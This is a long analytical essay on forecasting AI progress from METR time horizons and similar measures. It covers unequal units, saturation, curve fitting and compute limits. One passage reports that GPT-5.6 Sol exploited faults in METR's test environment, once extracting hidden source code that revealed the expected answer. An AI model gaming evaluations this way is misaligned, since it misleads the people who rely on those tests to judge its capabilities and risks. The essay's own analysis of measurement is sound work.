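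Lewis also plotted METR's horizons against the plain share of tasks each model solved. Each extra six percentage points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. An increase from 50% to 80% of tasks solved therefore corresponds to about five doublings, which makes the horizon about 32 times as long.

There is no more reason to treat ECI units as equal than to treat minutes as equal. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145 because of the statistical method, not because of any fact about intelligence. The zero is also arbitrary. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then changed the scale and now scores it at 150. The size of each step depends on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from a shift and a stretch. Other curves can fit the results just as well, although Lewis concedes that using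 a different one would leave the broad trend much the same.

Lewis suggests that a steady gain in score becomes a multiplication of minutes because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An exam question that takes a doctoral student in mathematics an hour might take an educated adult weeks of study, yet few would call the student hundreds of times more capable. A task's length also depends on who attempts it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers on tasks taken from METR's codebase.

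### Which claims need equal units

If horizon minutes were equal units of ability, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would count as a greater advance than all work on AI from Alan Turing to Opus 4.5. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719, a gain of 426. Lewis allows that the comparison may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon was very uncertain. But the problem doesn't depend on these two models, because every full doubling on an exponential curve adds as much as all the growth before it.

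One reply is that time is a real quantity and employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful, even if it is not twice as clever. But this is a claim about economic value, which needs its own evidence. Lewis notes that horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of working programmers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a heavily qualified 20% speed-up.

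Lewis's argument defeats the claim that AI ability is growing exponentially, but it is a much weaker objection to a forecast of when a measure will reach a stated level. In the table of invented models, the following year's model would score 160 if the pattern continued, which is 7.32 on the logarithmic column and 2.87 on the last column. A forecaster who converts both the trend and the threshold gets the same date from any of the three columns. The date formula works with METR's horizons for the same reason, whether or not a doubling from one hour to two is the same gain in ability as a doubling from 50 hours to 100.

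Such a forecast needs the pattern to continue into a range nobody has measured, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it was uneven within the measured range too. They used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a human, rather than assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's method on all twelve scores they tried.

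The correction matters most for models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes, and has little effect on the long-run trend. Nguyen and Fithian's own estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. But they warn that difficulty may not rise evenly with length for tasks longer than those in the current set. If difficulty barely rises between one week and one month, horizons will grow quickly through that range without much improvement in the models, and if it rises steeply, horizons will stall.

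Claims about speed are more vulnerable to Lewis's objection. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it measured progress in ECI points, and its central finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20. Ability is growing twice as fast only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much ability as a point lower down. If it represents half as much, the pace hasn't changed. The objection would not undermine the narrower claim that models reached a particular ECI score earlier than the old trend implied.

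Lewis suspects that unequal units also explain part of the acceleration that both the ECI and METR's time horizon show in 2024. Benchmarks published from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. METR's task set combines very short tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply, and the trend steepens at about the point where the two groups meet. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, but because unequal units may affect both measures, a forecaster shouldn't count them as two independent confirmations of a change in pace.

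### Clean tasks and ordinary work

A forecast in the measure's own units also has to relate to real-world outcomes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the tasks as unrealistic, describes engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The tasks can't support that conclusion, and METR agrees. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, set out the method's limits in a January 2026 note for METR.

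Kwa writes that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks might manage only three to eight minutes of such work. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. OpenAI found that, in a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly follow the hours required, and Kwa does not know why it didn't predict success.

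Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, partly because they need no knowledge of a particular company's code. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, since someone who knew the project would be faster. The tasks are also scored automatically, and developers use reinforcement learning to train models on this kind of task, so models are likely to be better at METR's tasks than at work of the same length that is harder to check.

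OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave outsiders a rare chance in November 2026 to compare benchmarks with work inside an AI company. It measures how AI agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models. A single time horizon for "research" would average over that difference.

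*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to calculate how far benchmarks overstate performance on real work. At 80% reliability, the horizons Naam derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models (about 12 minutes) and 41 times as long as Google's. He converted the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, so they are not METR's own measurements. He also answers the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. The ratio of 33 is uncertain, but only a very large error would eliminate the difference.

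A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing its slope. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon on ordinary work reaches any given level about 20 months after the benchmark horizon does. Naam believes the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predicted, but four months of data from one company are too few to establish this. If the gap did keep widening, adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

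### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

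Many of these errors barely change the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but keeps the same slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at seven months per doubling it moves a forecast date by a little over eight months.

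Errors that grow with task length are worse because they change the slope of the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the enlarged set of tasks that METR released in January 2026, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed timed attempts at only five of them. The other 26 lengths are estimates. If experts consistently overestimate how long such tasks take, the newest models' horizons are too long and the recent trend is too steep. Kwa argues that this would barely affect the doubling time since 2019, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, but he accepts that it could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

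The choice of tasks also affects the slope. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Extrapolating from o3, that moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon about seven months earlier. METR considers the new set better but concludes that the two sets probably differ in difficulty and so reflect slightly different trends.

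### How METR ran out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish between them. The time horizon has no maximum score, which was part of its appeal, but it is measured on tasks of limited length. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails.

Suppose METR used only eight tasks, each about 20 hours long, and success fell with task length at a fixed rate of β = 0.5. A model that solved five of the eight would have a horizon of about 41 hours. One more success would raise it to 92 hours, and another to nearly 300. METR's real calculation uses all its tasks, which makes the estimate more stable, but for a very strong model most of the information comes from the few longest tasks.

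In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted only a month earlier that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and in April Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that the chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

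The shortage of long tasks is one problem with measuring horizons, and models that exploit faults in the test environment are another. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

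A reader can convert a confidence interval into time by dividing its upper end by its lower end, taking the base-2 logarithm and multiplying by the doubling time. The table shows the results for METR's intervals, using a doubling time of 131 days.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Width in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.4 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.0 | 9 |
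| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 9.8 | 42 |

Fitting a line through many models averages out some of this uncertainty, but a forecast that starts from the newest model keeps all of it. If a forecast started from the last row, the date of any milestone would be uncertain by three and a half years, even before accounting for uncertainty about the future.

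METR still had to judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to assess a model's risks, but a forecaster can't use this conclusion as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR relied on the trend to reach it.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days,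 somewhat shorter than the 131 days METR had found for models since 2023.

The update also covers work that is harder to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update therefore restores METR's ability to measure long, checkable work, and gives direct evidence that a week-long horizon on such work does not carry over to tasks that depend on judgement. A forecast that uses the new horizon needs either a milestone made up mostly of checkable work or an argument that models' judgement will catch up.

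### When to stop using a measure

A measure can keep producing numbers long after they have stopped being informative. A reader can check for five signs of this from published figures:

- **The newest result lies beyond the hardest items.** A horizon of 71 hours from a set whose longest tasks take about 30 hours is an extrapolation, even though it appears on the chart as a data point.
- **The error range covers more growth than the forecast does.** If a milestone is three doublings away and the latest result is uncertain by three doublings, the model may already have reached it.
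- **A scoring decision matters more than a year of progress.** At 131 days per doubling, horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. The treatment of cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result by a factor of at least 24.
- **Faulty items set the ceiling.** If 2% of the tasks are broken, no model can honestly score above 98%. Kwa notes that every model would then appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.
- **A new version replaces the old one without re-testing the old models.** METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models when it enlarged its set in January 2026, and none from before 2023. Its trend since 2019 therefore joins results from two sets of tasks, and a bend near the join could come from the change of tasks rather than from the models.

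## Checking whether the data single out an exponential curve

The date formula assumes a constant doubling time, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Several other curves are also nearly straight over the range measured so far, so a forecaster needs a reason to prefer the exponential. The usual reason, that it fits the data closely, is weak evidence.

### How alike the curves look at first

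Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. The simplest sigmoid, called a logistic curve, can start in almost the same way:

y = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t))

Here t is the time in years and K is the ceiling. The growth rate falls as the curve approaches K, and is half the original rate when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. After this turning point, the quantity gains less each year than the year before.

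| Year | Exponential | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 5,000 | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 63 | 57 |
| 8 | 256 | 244 | 170 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 850 | 336 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,252 | 446 |

Up to year 6, the three curves are never more than about 11% apart. METR's error bars on time horizons have historically been a factor of about two in each direction (METR, 2026), so you could not tell the curves apart with measurements that imprecise. But by year 12, the exponential is nine times as high as the lower sigmoid.

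Forecasters often defend a curve by its R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. If we fit a straight line to the logarithms of the lower sigmoid's values for years 0 to 6, R² is 0.9998. Yet the line is the wrong curve, and in year 9 it passes a ceiling that the sigmoid never reaches. R² also tends to be high for any measure that has risen steadily over a wide range, because the rise accounts for most of the variation.

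METR's exponential had an R² of 0.98 in the main analysis, and Kwa and colleagues report at least 0.96 whichever data and method they used. Linear growth in the time horizon fitted poorly, and so did hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But Kwa and colleagues had only 12 frontier models, and they expected a curve with more adjustable constants to fit the noise rather than predict better. They wrote that unless the horizon shows signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

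A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits the time-horizon data as well as an exponential does. METR therefore goes too far on its results page when it calls the logistic a poor fit on the grounds that growth has shown no sign of slowing. Its sounder objection is that when all the data come from the early part of the curve, small differences between measurements can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings.

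Three measurements are enough to show this. Suppose a quantity measures 10, then 40 a year later, and then about 150 after another year. Only one logistic curve passes through three such points. If the last measurement is 140, the curve's ceiling is 640. At 150 the ceiling is 1,360, at 158 it is 7,120, and at 160 there is no ceiling because the growth is exactly exponential. A 13% error in the last measurement could therefore make a quantity that is about to level off look like one with room to grow 45-fold.

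### A sigmoid with its turning point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani proposed a sigmoid for METR's data in *Position*, a paper that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They placed the turning point in June 2025, so by their account growth had already begun to slow. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

Those figures depend on how one measures a miss. In minutes, the typical miss is about 5 for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. Squaring errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to the newest models, because only their horizons are long enough for a curve to miss them by much. Suppose a curve predicts 5 minutes for an old model whose horizon is 10, and 170 minutes for a new one whose horizon is 200. The squared errors are 25 and 900, so the second miss counts 36 times as much as the first.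 On a logarithmic scale, the first miss is one doubling and the second is about a quarter of one, so after squaring, the first counts about 18 times as much as the second.

METR fitted its exponential as a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimising squared error in clock time, then compared the curves by that same measure, which METR's fit wasn't designed to minimise. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also note that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and that their own models have more adjustable constants, which makes a close fit easier.

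A better test is to compare new models with what the sigmoid implied about them. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August. A sigmoid with its turning point between those values in June therefore has a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours.

In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR published a horizon above the sigmoid's ceiling: 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although the error range included the ceiling. For the next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR first reported about 14.5 hours, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records, and later corrected this to about 12. The 95% interval starts at 5.3 hours, so all of it is above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in its list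 of cases where forecasters wrongly expected a trend to flatten.

The Opus 4.6 result ruled out that sigmoid, but not sigmoids in general. A sigmoid with a ceiling of a thousand hours would have passed close to the new point, as an exponential would. Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their failed curve also shows that a curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly.

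They also proposed a second model, in which overall capability is the product of several components and each component follows its own sigmoid. For METR's data they used two components, the base ability that comes from training and the reasoning that developers added later. In the general version there are k techniques, which reach their turning points at intervals of α:

f(t) = σ(t − α) × σ(t − 2α) × … × σ(t − kα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

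When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. A technique far below its ceiling contributes a growth rate of about 1, and an exhausted technique contributes about 0. The growth rate of capability, which is the product of the techniques, is therefore roughly the number of techniques that still have room to improve. With three techniques and α equal to 3, capability at first grows about 20-fold per unit of time, then about sevenfold, then less than threefold, and then stops growing. Growth stays exponential only if a new technique arrives whenever an old one runs out.

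This plausibly explains how a series of methods that each level off could produce a straight line. It also means the forecaster is assuming that new methods will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues assumed the opposite, that progress will plateau unless there is a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and left it to others to judge how likely such a breakthrough is. They also acknowledged that establishing that the components multiply would take substantial work.

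Their combined model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and levelled off after that. On the long-run trend, the horizon in July 2026 would be between four and five hours. In November METR reported that the latest models could complete tasks that take people about a week, so the horizon did not level off anywhere near there. Unless the model's definition of a new technique is fixed in advance, a defender could explain away any result by saying that another technique must have arrived in the meantime.

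### Four curves, one set of data

The online essay *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* re-analysed METR's individual task results with Bayesian statistics. This method starts with a prior, a range of values considered plausible beforehand, and uses the data to narrow it. The essay estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a linear rise, which corresponds to an exponential rise in the horizon; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can either accelerate or slow down; and a saturating curve, which levels off.

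All four models fitted the data about equally well. They had similar scores for predicting omitted results, and their probability estimates were almost equally accurate. But their forecasts were very different. The table gives each model's average predicted date and 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability under the model) for two thresholds at 50% success.

| Growth of ability | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
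|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The forecasts in the first three rows are 10 months apart at one month of work and 31 months apart at 125 years, a level the essay mentions as a possible threshold for automating programming. The gap grows because curves that are close together near the data move further apart with each doubling beyond it. Going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or about 10.6 doublings. These take nearly four years on the exponential, at 4.3 months each, and 25 months on the quadratic, at an average of about 2.4 months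 each.

The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because the essay treats the human completion times as exact. Each interval also leaves out the uncertainty about which curve is correct. A range that includes this uncertainty has to cover all the curves, and for the longer threshold it runs from mid-2028 to late 2033 even without the saturating curve.

The fitted power law was accelerating, so within that family the data did not support growth slower than exponential. The essay also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the prior. A forecaster who reported the date as a finding would only be restating the initial assumption.

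Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the essay had left out the older models. He also appears to have written a reply guessing that the full record back to 2019 would favour the exponential or a power law that accelerates only slightly. A longer record should help to narrow the choice, because a curve that bends sharply upwards after 2023 may fit earlier years badly. But when the essay's author added the older results, the gap between the four scores shrank from 6 points to about 3. The longer record also had a bend that no single smooth curve matched well.

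In a follow-up, Korenblit fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The fitted break was in early 2024, and ability rose nearly eight times as fast after it. A method that divides weight between models according to how well they predict gave the broken line 64% of the weight, but Korenblit found that the two models fitted almost equally well and called the result a lean rather than a clear win. So the older data may leave fewer plausible smooth curves, but they also add another plausible model, a trend that changed slope once and could do so again.

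The choice of curve also changes how much other errors matter. The essay compared two meanings of an 80% horizon, one for a task of average difficulty for its length and the other for a task chosen at random from all tasks of that length. A few very hard tasks lower the second figure. Using it delays the one-month date by 20 months on the exponential, from February 2029 to October 2030, but by only 11 months on the quadratic, where later doublings take less time. The size of the gap between the two horizons is disputed. For the latest model in the data, the essay gave about 110 minutes for the first and 5 for the second, while METR's own figure was 42. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the essay's second figure was low because the essay mixed experts' rough guesses of task length with measured times.

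### Where the trend begins

Even if growth is exponential, forecasters have to decide which models to include. On its enlarged set of tasks, METR gives three doubling times, one for each of three starting years. The last column of the table shows when the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) at each doubling time, starting from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

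| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The forecasts are 17 months apart, although they use the same measure, kind of curve, starting model and threshold. METR's data fit a doubling time of seven months from 2019 onwards and four months from 2023 onwards.

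Starting the fit later describes the current pace better but leaves fewer data points. In exploratory work for METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues had nine models from 2023 and 2024. The models' horizons doubled about every six months, with very wide error bars. With only the 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months. They decided that extrapolating from so little data would not be robust, so they wrote tasks lasting only seconds, which let them measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend back to 2019.

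The longer record gives a steadier slope, but it predicts the future well only if progress still has the same causes as in 2019. There is evidence of a change. Epoch AI finds that progress on its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Korenblit also finds a break in 2024, but the three estimates of its size differ greatly. Part of the break may also come from the tasks, since the horizons of leading models were around then passing through the range of 2 to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy to cross.

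A forecaster who sees the slopes before choosing the starting year can pick almost any date in the table's range. The choice is more convincing when the reason for it is unrelated to the date it produces, such as the release of the first reasoning models. Even then, the forecaster has to argue that the new pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay written soon after METR enlarged its task set, put recent growth at about tenfold a year but expected a return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning so fast.

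That essay also calculates the lasting effect of a temporary burst. Two years with a doubling time of 3.5 months produce nearly seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the old pace. The horizon would then be roughly ten times as long as it would have been, and it would stay ahead by that factor after growth returned to normal. Returning to the old growth rate would therefore not restore the old date, because models would still be about two years ahead of the old trend. METR's latest reported doubling time, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months, so the expected slowdown had not yet appeared.

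### The newest points matter most and are the least certain

Exponential, accelerating and saturating curves differ mainly at the end of the record, so choosing between them depends mostly on data from the latest few models. Those models' horizons are also the hardest to measure, as METR's wide intervals showed.

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake in its calculation, an extra term that penalised steep curves. The term made every model's curve of success against task length too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and explains why the Opus 4.6 figure fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

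Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial, and the calculation can only fit such failures by making the curve shallower. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the changed record was strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR then tried other reasonable choices, with the following effects on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6:

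- Other formulas for the link between success and task length lowered it by up to about 35%.
- Leaving out tasks that METR had made public lowered it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this came from a few machine-learning research tasks at which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Correcting for errors in the task lengths lowered it by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The longest tasks in a noisy set are probably overestimates, because a task is more likely to be at the top of the list if someone guessed too high.

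The third figure is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. The lowest estimate in the note, which combines several of these changes, is 5 hours 9 minutes. That is still above the ceiling of the sigmoid with its turning point in June 2025, so that curve doesn't fit even after allowing for these doubts about the analysis.

These changes matter much more for claims that growth is accelerating, because most of them lower the newest horizons and leave older ones nearly unchanged. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.6 hours in August 2025. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours six months later, the horizon was doubling every 3.5 months; if it had one of 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time was 5.5 months. If a curve bends upwards at its last point, a reader should therefore check whether it still does when that point is analysed differently. One commenter on *METR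 Time Horizons* noted that at 80% success, Opus 4.6 was close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, with no sign of the jump that had caused excitement at 50%.

The long-run slope is much less sensitive than the bend, and ErnestScribbler found it to be robust. But the re-analysis could not test one possible bias. If METR tends to give harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks understate how long they would take the people who did the easier ones. This distortion would grow with difficulty and change the slope. According to METR's note, the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of formula.

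### Testing a fitted curve

How well a curve predicts recent results left out of the fit is a better test than how closely it fits the data. The clearest public example is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight curves on four measures of capability. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the early results and recorded its errors in predicting the later ones. It then added the next result to the early group and repeated the process until the data ran out. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead, so it couldn't choose a forecast length that favoured a particular answer. It also checked whether removing any single result would change which curve won.

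On three of the four measures, including METR's horizon, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted better than a single line. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not give a precise growth rate. A single straight line was best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

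Epoch AI was testing for acceleration, and none of its eight curves has a ceiling. The paired and broken lines could have bent downwards, but the other curves could only stay straight or speed up. A forecaster who uses the method to argue that a plateau is unlikely would have to add a curve that can level off. The whole check has four steps:

1. Fit several curves to the same data on the same scale, including at least one that accelerates and one that levels off.
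2. Leave out the latest results, predict them with each curve, and compare the errors with the uncertainty in the measurements.
3. Repeat the fit with different starting years, and with other reasonable estimates for the newest models.
4. Take the earliest and latest dates from the curves that survive, and don't claim more precision than that range allows.

The result for Claude Opus 4.6 can serve as a held-out test. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's horizon over the 73 days between their releases gives 6.9 hours with the doubling time since 2019, 7.8 hours with the one since 2023, and 9.4 hours with the one since 2024. METR measured 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The June 2025 sigmoid fails the test because its maximum, four and a half hours, is below that interval. All three exponential predictions fall within the interval, which is far too wide to separate them.

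In METR's November 2026 results, the horizon is a working week of 40 hours, about two doublings short of a month. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach a month around the middle of 2027. That is earlier than the average date from any of the curves in the Bayesian analysis, and more than six months before the start of the exponential's interval. This early date counts against the slower curves, although the new results include different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

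For a one-month horizon, the three starting years and the three curves that keep rising give central dates from February 2027 to September 2028. The data therefore support a forecast of "2027 or 2028, if growth doesn't level off", but not a forecast of a particular month. For tasks of 125 years, the curves' central dates differ by two and a half years. The forecasts for both task lengths assume that growth doesn't level off. A sigmoid with a high enough ceiling passes all these tests, and further curve-fitting can't show how likely it is. To judge that, a forecaster has to look at what is producing the growth and whether its supply can keep increasing.

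## Checking whether the inputs can keep growing

When a forecast rests only on a curve, the only evidence that growth will continue is past growth. A forecaster who also knows what produces the growth can check the forecast against company budgets, factory plans and the time it takes to build a power station. These can show that a slowdown is coming before it appears in the curve.

AI progress has six main inputs. Spending pays for chips, which need power to run. The chips provide compute for training, which also needs data. Researchers also use compute for experiments as they look for better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same amount of compute.

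Some of these inputs multiply, so a forecaster can work out how much each contributes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, is growing about 70% a year. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The compute these companies can buy therefore grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2, a year. If spending stopped rising, the factor would fall to 1.3. Most of the growth comes from higher spending, so a forecast that extends it depends mainly on spending continuing to rise.

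### A compute trend that could not last

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about tenfold a year. That compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go. Better chips explained only part of this growth. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, so the cost of a run rose almost as fast as its compute.

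Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford this. He put the cost of the largest experiment at roughly $10 million and assumed that the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. With those figures, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute rises tenfold a year. Falling prices offset a little of this, so the cost rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.3 years.
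2. Going from $10 million to $1 trillion takes five tenfold increases.
3. Five increases take 5.5 to 6.7 years, so the trillion-dollar run arrives between the end of 2023 and early 2025.

Carey set his own limit at $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP and comparable to the Manhattan Project at its peak. He concluded that a government could keep up with the trend for five or six years and a company for about four. Hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would add only three or four years. OpenAI had noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, "so absolute limits remain far away". Spending was far below those limits in dollars, but would reach them in five or six years if it grew tenfold a year.

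*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated the calculation with cloud prices. If the trend continued at constant prices, a single training run would cost more than the whole US GDP by June 2026. Doubling the compute per dollar every two years would delay that only until May 2027. The exact prices matter little, because at this rate of growth even a tenfold error in the starting cost moves the date by less than a year.

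The trend had already broken by then. The online note *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. Lohn and Musser wrote that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line implied.

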